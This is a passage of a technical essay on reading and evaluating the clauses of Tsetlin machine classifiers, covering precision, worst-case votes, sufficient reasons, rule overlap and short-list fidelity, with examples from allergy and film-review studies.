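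Weight still belongs in the listing because it is the number of votes a clause casts, but it can't replace the counts. In the allergy model, weight can't be used to rank the positive clauses, because all four have weight 1 while their precision ranges from 0.23 to 1.00.

### What published listings look like

Berge and colleagues made the first listings for text, and the invented allergy task here is modelled on their task. Their data came from patients admitted to a Norwegian hospital for orthopaedic surgery in 2014 and 2015. Health professionals had marked the allergy information, and each patient was labelled "allergy" or "no allergy". To balance the classes, the researchers cut the data to 431 patients, whose records held 76,319 documents.

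The machine had 500 clauses and treated each patient's entire record as one bag of words. "Rash" and "penicillin" could therefore satisfy a clause even if they came from notes written years apart, which is easy to forget when reading the clause as a sentence.

In the 2018 version of the study, Berge and colleagues reported overall precision of 70.3% and recall of 70.2% for the classifier, each with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. Two much simpler methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression, did about equally well. In the 2019 version, Berge and colleagues reported a peak accuracy of 79.1% during a long training run, but suggested that this may reflect temporary overfitting to the test set. Accuracy later settled at 68–69%. A listing of the classifier's clauses therefore describes a model that misclassifies about three patients in ten.

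Many terms in the published comparison of clauses with a decision tree make medical sense, including drugs such as Zyrtec and cortisone, allergens such as grass and pollen, and signs such as urticaria (hives) and itchy skin. The comparison also contains "stiansand", a fragment of a city's name, and some of the machine's clauses included the name of a hospital doctor. Finding such terms is a very good reason to print clauses. Berge and colleagues suggest removing false terms by hand before medical use. This changes the model, because a clause that loses a literal fires on at least as many records as before, and usually more, so someone has to measure it again.

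For film reviews, the same study printed five "typical" clauses of the machine's 20,000. One negative clause combined "wonderful movie" with "but then", a good example of what a clause can express and a word list can't. But "typical" is a judgement, and it doesn't indicate how often a clause fires or how often it is right.

Reliable counts would also have been hard to add for the hospital data. The researchers tested on a tenth of the patients at a time, or about 43 people. A clause that covers 4% of patients, as C1 does, would fire on about two of them.

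*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) selects words by a different criterion, the state of each literal's automaton. GPT-4o divided each class into finer reasons, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote 200 short texts for each reason. A Tsetlin machine then learned 150 clauses per reason from these texts. The researchers took from each clause the literals whose automata were more than five steps above the inclusion threshold and pooled them into a word list. For "positive due to plot", the list includes "story", "engaging", "twist" and "script".

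These lists are very easy to read. However, an automaton's position shows how firmly training has settled on a literal, and training can settle firmly on a common word that isn't a precise sign of the class. The clauses also come from text that GPT-4o wrote to order, so "championship AND rain" as a pattern for sport affected by weather probably reflects GPT-4o's writing more than real sports news.

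### Shorter clauses and fewer negations

Clauses learned from text can be far too long to print. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2023) shows three clauses for football from an ordinary Tsetlin machine trained on BBC sports reports. Two of them have 329 and 331 literals, and the ordinary machine's clauses relied heavily on negations.

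The remedy for long clauses is a soft cap on the number of literals. When a clause exceeds the cap, Type I feedback treats it as if it had not fired, so the algorithm pushes all its literals towards exclusion until the clause is short enough again. The cap does not apply to Type II feedback, which can still add literals to stop a wrong firing, so the average length can exceed the cap. With the cap, the football clauses had two or three literals and were clearly about football.

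The table gives accuracy, with the average number of literals per clause in brackets. Each accuracy is the lowest of the five runs' best results.

| Data | No cap | Best result with a cap | Cap of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC sports reports | 94.1% (44.1) | 99.1% (1.9), cap 8 | 98.7% (1.6) |
| Types of question (TREC) | 85.8% (96.2) | 93.2% (1.1), cap 32 | 91.8% (1.1) |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 84.2% (27.0) | 87.7% (4.1), cap 64 | 81.6% (1.1) |
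| Reuters news (R8) | 95.8% (21.8) | 95.3% (1.4), cap 32 | 95.1% (1.1) |
| Handwritten digits, read in patches | 99.3% (40.3) | 99.3% (13.4), cap 16 | 40.9% (18.6) |

On the text data, the cap does little or no harm and often helps. On the digits, a cap of 1 is too tight for a clause to become accurate, because it needs several literals to describe a shape and its position. Type II feedback keeps adding literals and Type I feedback keeps removing them, so the clauses end up inaccurate and fairly long.

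The paper also analyses a simpler case, the rule "exactly one of two features is true". Each half of this rule needs two literals, and a machine with a cap of 1 can't reliably settle on either half.

With an average of 1.1 literals per clause, most of the clauses are probably single words, so the listing is close to a list of words and shows very few combinations.

Shorter clauses aren't necessarily easier to recognize. In one experiment, a Tsetlin machine sorted handwritten zeros and ones without labels, and people judged whether its clauses, drawn as pictures, were recognizable. They recognized 86.5% of the positive clauses with no cap on clause length, 88.8% with a cap of 1,200 literals and 84.9% with a cap of 400. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

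Using fewer clauses also makes each one shorter. On handwritten digits without patches, a machine with 8,000 clauses and no cap averaged 47.7 literals per clause and reached 98.3% accuracy, while one with 250 clauses averaged 4.0 literals and reached 97.0%. Very small models are less dependable. In the bankruptcy experiments, Abeyrathna and colleagues found that integer-weighted machines with ten clauses averaged 81% accuracy over 50 runs, compared with 99.6% for machines with 100 clauses. The one-question model above came from a successful run.

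Negated literals are hard to display even in short clauses. "The word 'infection' is absent" is clearer than "not infection", which sounds like a diagnosis. Hiding the negations is riskier, because C4 and N2 would have nothing left to print and C3 would appear as "rash AND reaction". That is a different clause, which fires on at least 10 notes instead of 6, since the 10 notes that C1 shares with C2 contain both words. For a clause with 300 negations, a reasonable compromise is to remove each one in turn and count again. If removing a whole group leaves every count on the held-out data unchanged, the listing can replace that group with a number, such as "and 290 absent words".

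A more drastic solution is to train without negations, as Gao and colleagues did in the first stage of their method. They acknowledge that this limits what the clauses can express, particularly negation and contrast. In the allergy model, it would rule out N2, a useful clause that fires on 66% of notes. In one of their examples, the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" triggers the clause "immune AND suppression" after their method adds related words. They count the resulting label, immune evasion, as a correction. That may be right if the label marks the topic of a text, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a finding, as with "no reaction to penicillin".

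Their final classifier uses the extracted words as extra features and allows negations again. It reached 92.1% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary Tsetlin machine. On short film phrases, it reached 85.2%, compared with 75.6%. The extra features may account for all of these gains, so the results don't show how accurate a machine without negations would be.

One can also build the entire classifier as a short list. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* starts with hundreds of rules taken from boosted decision trees. It keeps those that exceed a minimum precision, set between 0.60 and 0.95, and have no more than three to five conditions. One of its algorithms then selects up to 12 rules by repeatedly picking the one with the widest coverage and discarding any remaining rule that overlaps with it too much.

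Across twelve datasets, these rule sets averaged about seven rules with at most four conditions each. On average, at least one rule applied to 97% of the test cases, compared with 35% for decision sets trained on the same candidate rules. Average accuracy was 85%, compared with 82% for decision sets, and on seven of the datasets it matched or exceeded a random forest's. One printed rule, which has no negated conditions and doesn't depend on votes from rules that aren't shown, predicts heart disease for patients over 41 who have no typical chest pain symptoms and whose maximum heart rate is at most 159.

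This approach doesn't transfer well to the finished clauses of a Tsetlin machine. A minimum precision of 0.60 would remove C2 and C4 from the allergy model, and the remaining positive clauses, C1 and C3, fire on at most 46 of the 1,000 notes. The rule-set method needs rules that are each good enough to classify a case alone, whereas a Tsetlin machine can benefit from a clause that is right only half the time.

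## Does a listed clause decide the cases it applies to?

A listed clause usually doesn't decide the cases it applies to. Note B from the first section contains both words in C1 ("rash AND penicillin"), but the model leaves it unflagged because N1's two votes against outweigh C1's one. C1 is right on 38 of its 40 notes, but this precision of 0.95 doesn't affect the vote sum, which depends only on weights. A reader who sees such high precision in the listing could easily mistake C1 for a rule that the model applies to every note with both words.

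The two clauses can't conflict often in the hospital's data. N1 fires on only four allergy notes, and C1 fires on only two notes that aren't allergy notes, so both can fire on at most six of the 1,000 notes. C1's precision is also a poor guide to which clause is right in a conflict, because it is an average over 40 notes, and N1 doesn't fire on at least 34 of them.

### The worst-case vote

A clause settles its cases only if its own votes are enough whatever the other clauses do. Take a positive clause of weight w, and let m be the lowest vote sum that the other clauses can produce on any input where it fires. The model is certain to flag every such input if

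w + m > 0.

For a negative clause of weight w, let M be the highest vote sum that the other clauses can produce on inputs where the negative clause fires. If M − w ≤ 0, the model never flags any of those inputs.

| Clause | Its votes | Worst vote sum from the other clauses | Total | Settles its cases? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1: rash AND penicillin | +1 | −2 (infection and fever, no reaction) | −1 | no |
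| C2: reaction | +1 | −2 (infection and fever, no rash) | −1 | no |
| C3: rash AND reaction AND not fever | +1 | +1 (infection, no penicillin) | 2 | yes |
| C4: not infection | +1 | −2 (neither rash nor reaction) | −1 | no |
| N1: infection AND fever | −2 | +2 (rash, penicillin and reaction) | 0 | yes, on a tie |
| N2: not rash AND not reaction | −2 | +1 (no infection) | −1 | yes |

Only one of the four positive clauses decides the cases it applies to, and it applies to six notes in 1,000. N1 decides its cases only because a sum of 0 means no flag in this model, and it would not decide them under Granmo's tie rule.

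In text models, positive and negative clauses routinely vote on the same input. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four clauses for film reviews. A comment that praises an old serial as friendly and charming fires both positive clauses, but also a negative clause that requires only that "excellent", "good" and "like" be absent. The comment is therefore classified as positive by two votes to one. Clauses that only require words to be absent fire on most short texts, so nearly every short review will get some votes against its eventual class.

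With five features there are only 32 possible inputs, and finding the worst case takes a few minutes by hand. With thousands of features nobody can try every input, but there is a cheap lower bound. For any condition, whether or not it is a clause of the model,

vote sum ≥ (weight of the positive clauses that the condition forces to fire) − (weight of the negative clauses that it does not rule out).

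If the right-hand side is above zero, the condition guarantees a flag. "Rash AND penicillin" forces C1 to fire and rules out N2 but not N1, so its bound is 1 − 2 = −1. The bound and its mirror image for negative clauses give the right answer for all six clauses here. In other models, the bound can be too low. If one negative clause requires "fever" and another requires its absence, they can never fire together, but the bound subtracts both. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes a similar test for boosted trees. The test adds the lowest score each tree could give and checks that the total still has the correct sign.

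An exact answer needs a SAT solver, a program that either finds true/false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Przybysz and colleagues translated entire Tsetlin machines, including the vote counts, into such conditions. They then used the solver to check whether adding or removing one word could change the class of a film review. For a machine with 1,000 clauses and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the check finished for all 100 reviews tested, taking about 11 seconds per review on average. The machine had classified all 100 correctly, but adding or removing one word could change the class of 44.

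On a harder problem, handwritten digits with 2,000 clauses and up to five changed pixels, the solver finished none of 200 cases within five minutes each. An exact worst-case test of every clause in a large machine may therefore be infeasible, which makes the easily computed bound more useful than it looks.

### Deleting a clause

C3 is at the top of the precision list, but deleting it would change no prediction, on these 1,000 notes or any others. Every note that fires C3 contains "reaction", so C2 also fires and neither negative clause can. The vote sum is at least 2 with C3 and at least 1 without it, so the prediction is positive either way.

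Deleting a positive clause of weight w changes the prediction only on inputs where the clause fires and the vote sum is above 0 but no higher than w. Deleting C1 changes the prediction for only one of the 32 possible combinations of words, a note with "rash", "penicillin" and "infection" but neither "reaction" nor "fever". Deleting C2 changes the prediction for two combinations, and so does deleting C4. Deleting N2 changes it for four, and deleting N1 changes it for five.

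However, some combinations are far more common than others. N2's four combinations cover the notes that contain none of "rash", "reaction" and "infection". Of the 1,000 notes, 700 lack "infection" and only 340 contain "rash" or "reaction", so at least 360 contain none of the three words. Without N2, C4 would flag all of these notes.

Deleting clauses one at a time can also mislead, because one clause may back up another. Without C2, only C3 flags a note with "rash", "reaction" and "infection" but neither "penicillin" nor "fever". Deleting C2 alone changes the output for two combinations, deleting C3 alone changes it for none, and deleting both changes it for three.

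Tsetlin machines have many such backup clauses, because the voting target T still allows groups of similar clauses. Suppose 25 clauses of weight 1 have learned the same pattern and are the only ones that fire on an input. Deleting any one of them lowers the vote sum from 25 to 24 without changing the prediction. If we tested deletions one at a time, all 25 would seem dispensable, although deleting them all would lose the pattern. The fidelity of a whole short list therefore has to be measured separately.

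A finer test measures the score as well as the class. The training method of Shende and colleagues similarly calculates the change in loss, ΔL, that would result from flipping a clause's output. It then gives the clause feedback with probability 1 − e^(−λ|ΔL|), where λ is a rate that the user sets. If the clause was firing, flipping its output is equivalent to deleting it for that example. The loss can change even when the class doesn't, so each clause in the group of 25 could still show a small effect.

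### Reasons that are not clauses

The model flags every note that contains "rash" but not "infection", although "rash AND not infection" is not one of its clauses. C4 fires and N1 can't, because "infection" is absent. N2 can't fire because "rash" is present. The vote sum is therefore at least 1. Neither literal is enough alone. A note with "rash", "infection" and "fever" but not "reaction" gets no flag, and neither does a note with none of the five words.

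A condition like this is a minimal sufficient reason, or abductive explanation. It is sufficient because the model gives the same class to every input that meets it, and minimal because dropping any literal makes it insufficient. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, call this the global form. The local form is a set of features whose values in a given input are enough to fix the prediction.

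The six-clause model has seven minimal sufficient reasons.

| Prediction | Minimal sufficient reason | Is it a clause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | rash AND not infection | no |
| Flag | reaction AND not infection | no |
| Flag | reaction AND not fever | no (C3 without "rash") |
| Flag | rash AND penicillin AND not fever | no (C1 with "not fever" added) |
| No flag | infection AND fever | yes, N1 |
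| No flag | not rash AND not reaction | yes, N2 |
| No flag | infection AND not reaction AND not penicillin | no |

None of the four reasons for a flag is a clause, so even a list of all the positive clauses would not show them directly. C4's single literal is part of two of these reasons, although its precision of 0.23 made the clause look nearly useless. The last reason in the table would be especially hard to find in such a list, because it covers the note that contains only "rash" and "infection", on which no clause fires.

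One prediction can have several minimal reasons. C1 and C4 both fire on Note A, but neither clause is enough on its own to guarantee the flag. The flag is certain given "rash AND not infection", and also given "rash AND penicillin AND not fever". The second reason is longer but still minimal, because dropping any of its three literals would make the flag uncertain.

A sufficient reason also does not show how large the vote sum is. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that abductive explanations are correct only with respect to the predicted class. "Rash AND not infection" covers notes with a vote sum of 1 and notes with a vote sum of 4, and it does not guarantee that the patient really has an allergy.

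### Overlap and redundancy in learned rules

Each rule in a decision set is supposed to give the class by itself, so it is a problem if two rules with different predictions can fire on the same input. Siala and colleagues call this negative overlap. The six-clause model has eight pairs of opposing clauses, and three of them overlap: C1 with N1, C2 with N1, and C4 with N2.

Siala and colleagues use a SAT solver to find every pair of rules that make different predictions but whose conditions can both be true for the same input. The search uses background knowledge, a set of constraints that every valid input must meet, such as that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000. A similar check of whether all the rules can fail at once shows whether the default rule is ever needed.

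They also test for redundancy. A rule is redundant if other rules for the same class already cover every valid input that it covers. C3 is redundant in this sense because of C2. A literal is redundant if removing it doesn't change which inputs the rules for that class cover between them. This can happen in two ways:

- The rest of the rule already implies the literal. If only people aged 18 or over have a salary, a rule that requires a salary doesn't need "age above 10".
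- Removing the literal extends the rule only to inputs that another rule for the same class covers. If one rule covers everyone with a salary and a size of 140, a second rule for the same class that requires a salary and a size other than 140 can drop the condition on size.

The tests for redundancy don't apply to voting models, where each copy of a clause adds a vote. A second copy of C2 would be redundant in a decision set, but in the six-clause model it would raise the sum for a note with all five words from 0 to 1, and the model would flag the note.

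Siala and colleagues then prove that if a fired rule has no negative overlap with any other rule, its conditions are a sufficient reason for the prediction, so a reader can trust the rule as an explanation. The reason is also minimal if the whole set is free of negative overlap and the fired rule has no redundant literals.

The first result holds for votes too. If no opposing clause can fire alongside a clause, nothing can cancel its votes, which is why C3 decides its cases. The reverse doesn't hold: N1 overlaps with C1 and C2 but still decides its cases because of its weight.

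To see how often learned rules meet these conditions, Siala and colleagues tested several popular tools. Orange, a data-mining toolkit, produced 127 decision sets with an average of 175 rules. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped. Boomer, which learns rules by boosting (adding each new rule to correct the errors of earlier ones), produced 180 rule sets with an average of 97 rules, and 99% of such pairs overlapped. However, Boomer's rule sets had 49 distinct outputs on average, which suggests that the outputs are numerical scores, so some of these pairs may push the prediction in the same direction by different amounts.

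Redundant rules were less common, appearing in 16 of the Orange sets and 42 of the Boomer sets. Decision trees can't have overlapping rules, but their paths contained many unnecessary conditions. In 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a standard library, at least one condition could be dropped because another path to the same class covered the extra inputs. On average, a third of the conditions in these trees were redundant. The check ran out of time on the other 21 trees. For trees from a tool that searches for the best possible tree, the average was 10%.

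The last experiment examined Anchors, a widely used method that explains single predictions of any model with a short rule. Siala and colleagues generated Anchors explanations for four kinds of model on three datasets and looked for contradictions among them. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with opposing predictions overlapped. Even a low percentage can mean many contradictions. For a neural network that predicts income, 3.6% of these pairs overlapped, which amounted to 3,212 contradictions among 597 explanations.

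Unnecessary literals are also common in Tsetlin machines. *ETHEREAL* (2025) notes that a literal that is always true carries no information but can still enter many clauses without reducing accuracy. When its machine learned handwritten digits, pixels near the outline of a digit tended to appear in clauses of one polarity, while pixels near the border of the image tended to appear in both. *Pruning Literals for Highly Efficient Explainability at Word Level* (2024) explains that such literals persist because they don't affect the prediction, so training does little to remove them. Its method deletes between 5% and 50% of the literals after training, starting with those that occur in the fewest clauses. Rarity is only a rough substitute for a logical test, since a rare literal may be the one that stops a clause from firing wrongly.

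### Does overlap matter in practice?

These percentages count every possible input, including ones that may never occur. Siala and colleagues did allow for background knowledge, but in the experiments they generated it automatically to keep numerical conditions consistent, so that a length couldn't be both 17 and above 30. This knowledge would not exclude a combination that is logically possible but doesn't occur in real life.

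In the six-clause model, C1 and N1 overlap on at most six notes in 1,000, while C4 and N2 overlap on at least 360. Counting overlapping pairs gives these two conflicts equal weight, so the share of real cases on which both clauses fire is a better guide to everyday behaviour.

Looking only at the data has the opposite weakness. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) points out that Lakkaraju and colleagues define overlap by the examples in the dataset, so their rules can still contradict each other on new cases. A hospital that needs a guarantee has to consider those cases too.

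*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle course between a guarantee for every input and a count on old data. It allows an explanation to fail with a small probability, which makes the explanation shorter. How often the explanation holds then depends on how likely each input is. "Rash AND penicillin" leads to a flag for six of the eight combinations of the other three words, or 75%. On the hospital's notes, it leads to a flag at least 34 times out of 40, or 85%, because the exceptions are rare.

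A different objection is that overlap often makes a model accurate. Siala and colleagues say that Boomer's extensive overlap is to be expected, since boosting relies on it to build strong classifiers, but that it makes explanations hard to compute. Obregon found that averaging the probabilities of several overlapping rules extracted from tree ensembles reduced the log-loss, a penalty for confident wrong answers, even when the rules stayed the same.

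This seems a good defence of overlap in voting models, where two opposing clauses are evidence on both sides. It doesn't help a reader who assumes that one of those clauses decides the case.

### Do interpretable models still need explanations?

The best-known argument for readable models is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin objects to training a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. The second model can't match the first perfectly, or there would be no need for the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. Even a model that matches closely may rely on different features. An approximation of a criminal-risk score could depend on race when the score itself uses only age and criminal history, because these are correlated with race.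 Rudin argues that an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data with meaningful features, where very different methods often perform about equally well. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

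Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that there are good reasons to use such models, but deny that people can explain a model's predictions just by reading it. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can find, by inspection, a set of features that is sufficient for a prediction and includes no unnecessary ones, and even simple models can fail this test.

In one example, a small decision tree for noughts and crosses tests five features to classify a position, but two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. There is also a proof that a path can test every feature when one would be enough.

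In decision lists, the fired rule may not be a correct explanation. In another of their examples, a rule fires because features 2, 4 and 6 are true. If features 1 and 3 changed while those three stayed true, an earlier rule would fire and give the opposite answer. A correct minimal reason is that features 4 and 6 are true and feature 3 is false, which drops the fired rule's condition on feature 2 and adds one on feature 3.

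Saying what would have changed the prediction can be even harder. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that just deciding whether some other input would get a different class from a decision list is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

They then measured this redundancy in trained models. The explanation was the path for trees, and for decision lists it was the fired rule plus one condition for each earlier opposing rule, showing why that earlier rule hadn't fired. On the datasets with the most redundancy, an average of about 60% of the literals were unnecessary in explanations from one tree-learning tool, and about 50% in explanations from decision lists. On many datasets, some predictions had explanations with no redundancy.

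Redundancy is a milder fault than conflict. A tree path with unnecessary conditions is still a true explanation, although it takes longer to read and may suggest that irrelevant features matter. But assuming that a clause such as C1 decides every case it applies to leads to false predictions about the model.

Rudin's examples largely avoid the second problem. All three rules in the reoffending list predict an arrest, so they cannot conflict, and whichever one fires is a sufficient reason for the prediction. Similarly, in Rudin's example of a model that refuses a loan if any one of several conditions holds, each condition that holds is what Rudin calls a "defining reason" for the refusal. An approval has no such single reason, because it requires every condition to fail.

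Rudin also recommends scoring systems, which add up a few points. One example for reoffending has five items worth 1 or −1 each. These are voting models, so a single item may not settle the result, but a reader can check every combination of five items. A Tsetlin machine with thousands of clauses is also transparent, since anyone can inspect all its parts, but nobody can check all their combinations by hand. Sokol and Vogt, in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, similarly argue that for readable models in general, transparency is necessary for explanation but not enough.

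Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models doesn't apply to sufficient reasons, because a solver proves them from the model itself, without a second model whose predictions could differ. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev see efficient explanation as an important reason to use simple models. Their redundancy checks took a small fraction of a second per prediction, and Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) found in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that their method for decision lists worked well at realistic sizes.

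The amount of computation needed to check whether a clause decides its cases depends on the kind of model. Ordyniak and colleagues show that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees, although decision sets look simpler to read. The check may take too long for large voting models, where Przybysz and colleagues ran into time limits. A listing can still report the easily computed bound for each clause, which identifies some of the clauses that are certain to decide their cases.

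## How much of the model does a short list leave out?

The tests so far take one clause at a time, but a reader with a short list also needs to know how much its clauses cover together. In the six-clause model, the two most precise positive clauses, C3 and C1, together fire on at most 44 of the 200 allergy notes, so a list of these two leaves at least 156 notes unaccounted for.

### Recall, vote share and fidelity

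The most direct measure is the recall of the whole list, the share of a class's examples on which at least one listed clause fires. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* defines the coverage of a rule set in the same way, counting each example once however many rules fire on it. Adding the recalls of single clauses can overstate the list's recall, because it counts some examples more than once. C1 has a recall of 0.19 and C2 has 0.75, which add up to 0.94, but both fire on 10 of the same allergy notes, so together they cover 178 of 200, or 0.89. The recalls of all four positive clauses add up to 1.78, although recall can't exceed 1.

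Recalls do add up when no two rules can fire on the same input. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) extracts rules from a neural network using a decision tree, whose paths never overlap, so the recall of a set of rules is the sum of their individual recalls. The method can keep a fixed number of rules or add rules until recall on the training data passes a target. A recall target is also a sensible way to set the length of a clause list. In the allergy example, C2 and C1 are enough to pass a target of 85%.

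Vote share measures how much of the voting comes from the listed clauses. If clause k has weight w and fires on n examples, it casts w × n votes, and

vote share = (votes cast by the listed clauses) / (votes cast by all clauses).

The four positive clauses cast 40 + 300 + 6 + 700 = 1,046 votes on the 1,000 notes. N1 casts 400 and N2 casts 1,320, which makes 2,766 in total. C3 and C1 cast 46 of these, or 1.7%.

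Fidelity is how often a model with only the listed clauses, and the same weights and threshold, agrees with the full model. Obregon measures this on held-out cases for simplified rules taken from tree ensembles. Suppose the full six-clause model flags 320 of the 1,000 notes. Parts of the table are ranges because some of the overlaps between clauses aren't known.

| Clauses kept | Allergy notes covered | Vote share | Fidelity |
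| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0% | 68% |
| C3, C1 | 38–44 | 2% | 71–73% |
| C2, C1 | 178 | 12% | 97–99% |
| C4, C2 | at least 161 | 36% | at most 62% |
| C4, C2, N2 | at least 161 | 84% | at least 95% |

A model with no clauses never flags a note, so it agrees with the full model on the 680 notes (68%) that the full model leaves unflagged. Fidelity should be compared with this baseline, just as precision should be compared with the base rate. The 71–73% fidelity for the two most precise clauses is only slightly above the baseline.

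C2 and C1 perform very well together with only an eighth of the votes. Most of the other votes come from C4 and N2, which fire together on at least 360 notes, where N2 always outvotes C4. If both are left out, the vote sum on those notes is 0 and the model still doesn't flag them. Vote share includes votes that cancel each other, so it can greatly understate how much of the model a short list captures.

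A short list's share of the votes can also overstate how much of the model it captures. C4 and C2, the two most general positive clauses, cast 96% of the positive votes, but the model reduced to them performs worse than an empty list. Without N2 to outvote it, C4 flags 700 notes. Adding N2 fixes this, which is a strong reason to include the main negative clauses in any list meant to describe the model.

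Fidelity also depends on the inputs, because a short list can describe ordinary cases well and unusual ones poorly. C2 and C1 agree with the full model on at least 97% of the hospital's notes but on only 25 of the 32 possible combinations of words, or 78%. The two clauses leave out N1's veto, for example, which matters only on notes that contain "infection" and "fever" together with one of the allergy signs.

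### A dozen clauses out of thousands

Real lists contain a much smaller share of a model's clauses. A dozen clauses would be 0.12% of the 10,000 in the film-review model of Shende and colleagues and 0.015% of the 80,000 in their face model. Models of this size are normal: the benchmark models that Thambawita and colleagues took from existing software have 2,000 clauses for each handwritten digit and 10,000 for each class of film review.

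A short list leaves out somewhat less of the model than the number of clauses suggests, because many clauses are near-copies. *The Weighted Tsetlin Machine* (2019) proposes replacing the copies with one clause of larger weight, whose vote share then includes the votes of all the copies it replaced.

A dozen clauses can't account for much of a large vote sum. The film-review model under standard training had a voting target T of 10,000. If a clear-cut review has a vote sum near that target, twelve clauses would each need to contribute more than 400 votes to make up half of it.

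Another option is to train a smaller model. In trial runs on the film reviews, Shende and colleagues trained machines with 500 clauses and fewer words as features. The best of these reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the final version with 10,000 clauses. This is a small loss for a model with one-twentieth as many clauses, but 500 clauses are still far more than most people will read.

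### Counting literals across all clauses

Several methods summarize all the clauses without showing any of them in full. The simplest is Blakely and Granmo's feature score, the share of all clauses that are positive and include a given literal. For a numeric feature such as income, the method adds up the scores of all the yes/no questions about it. The scores take so little computation that they can be tracked during training.

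Blakely and Granmo compared the scores with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. On 30 measurements of cells from breast masses, nearly all of the ten strongest features had similar relative strength in both, apart from the one that SHAP ranked first. The SHAP values came from a different model, a set of boosted trees. The agreement therefore suggests that both models found the strong features in the data, but it is weaker evidence that the counts describe how the Tsetlin machine makes its predictions.

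The same paper analysed the reoffending records from Broward County, with race removed. The seriousness of the charge had the highest score for predicting both low and high risk. Rudin's three-rule list for the same county doesn't use the charge but had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A feature can evidently have the highest score in one model without being necessary for predicting the outcome.

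Literal counts don't reflect how often a clause fires. In the six-clause model, "penicillin" and "not infection" both score 1/6, although C1 casts 40 votes on the hospital's notes and C4 casts 700. The counts also leave out which literals occur together, which is a larger loss. For example, two models might each have four clauses of weight 1 and use two words, x and y.

| | Clauses for the class | Clauses against the class |
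| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | x AND NOT y; NOT x AND y | x AND y; NOT x AND NOT y |
| Model B | x AND y; NOT x AND NOT y | x AND NOT y; NOT x AND y |

Exactly one clause fires on any input. Model A assigns the class when exactly one of the words is present, and Model B assigns it when both or neither are, so the two models give opposite answers on every input. But "x", "not x", "y" and "not y" each occur in one positive clause out of four, so every literal scores 1/4 in both models. Some methods subtract the count for the negated literal from the count for the plain one. Both words then score zero in both models, even though both affect the answer.

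This may not be a serious problem for text. On text, the machines capped at one literal per clause had few combinations of literals to lose, and they came within three percentage points of the uncapped machines or beat them.

Halenka, Granmo and colleagues (2025) tested such scores more directly in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines*, comparing 23 ways of ranking features, including several that weight each literal by the votes of its clauses. For each ranking, they removed or scrambled the top features and measured the accuracy of ten newly trained machines. Accuracy should fall quickly if the ranking is good.

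The scores from inside the machine did reasonably well and took little computation. However, a chi-squared test, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with the label without using the model, was among the best methods. Halenka and colleagues think this is mostly because of how they turned numbers into yes/no questions. Another reason is that new machines make the predictions in the evaluation, so a ranking scores well if its top features carry information about the label, whether or not the original machine relied on them.

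Two of the generated datasets, one based on parity and one on interactions between features, cannot show how the rankings handle combinations of features, because the machine's clauses had not captured the combinations that a score would need to identify. Even with all features, its accuracy on these two-class problems was 44% and 51%, which is about chance.

### Frequent sub-clauses

Counting groups of literals instead of single literals keeps some of the combinations. In *Using Tsetlin Machine to discover interpretable rules in natural language processing applications*, Saha, Granmo and Goodwin (2021) collected clauses from many rounds of training and applied frequent itemset mining, which finds sets of items that often occur together. Here the items are literals, and a frequent set is a fragment that many clauses share. A literal that entered a clause by accident is unlikely to appear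 in many others, so the mining filters it out.

In one task, the machine had to recognize sentences that describe a cause and its effect, such as "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure". The features were single words and pairs of adjacent words. More than 300 runs produced a description that begins "caused by" OR "causes" OR "triggered by" OR "resulted in" OR "been caused by" OR "radiating from" OR "lead to". These phrases match what linguists call causal connectives. The classifier was right on 93.5% of sentences.

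The list summarizes the task well, but it is less clear how well it summarizes a model. It pools phrases from hundreds of machines with 40 clauses each, and no single machine need contain all of them. Nearly every printed entry is one word or a pair of adjacent words, so most of the combinations come from using word pairs as input rather than from the clauses. The phrases are also only signs of the class. For example, a sentence about heat "radiating from" a stove might or might not count as cause and effect.

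Saha and colleagues compared the frequent fragments from a 4,000-clause machine for tweet sentiment with eight existing lexicons of emotional words. The fragments covered between 83.2% and 92.2% of the entries in each lexicon that occur in the tweets.

These percentages are less impressive given the size of the summaries. The largest lexicon had 29,249 entries in the data, and the fragments covered 85.7% of them, or about 25,000, which is far from a short list. Coverage also doesn't penalize words outside the lexicon, so a summary containing every word in the tweets would score 100%. Finding the emotional words was evidently much easier than classifying the tweets, since the classifier was right on only 69.4% of them, about the same as a support vector machine, an older standard method.

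### Feature graphs

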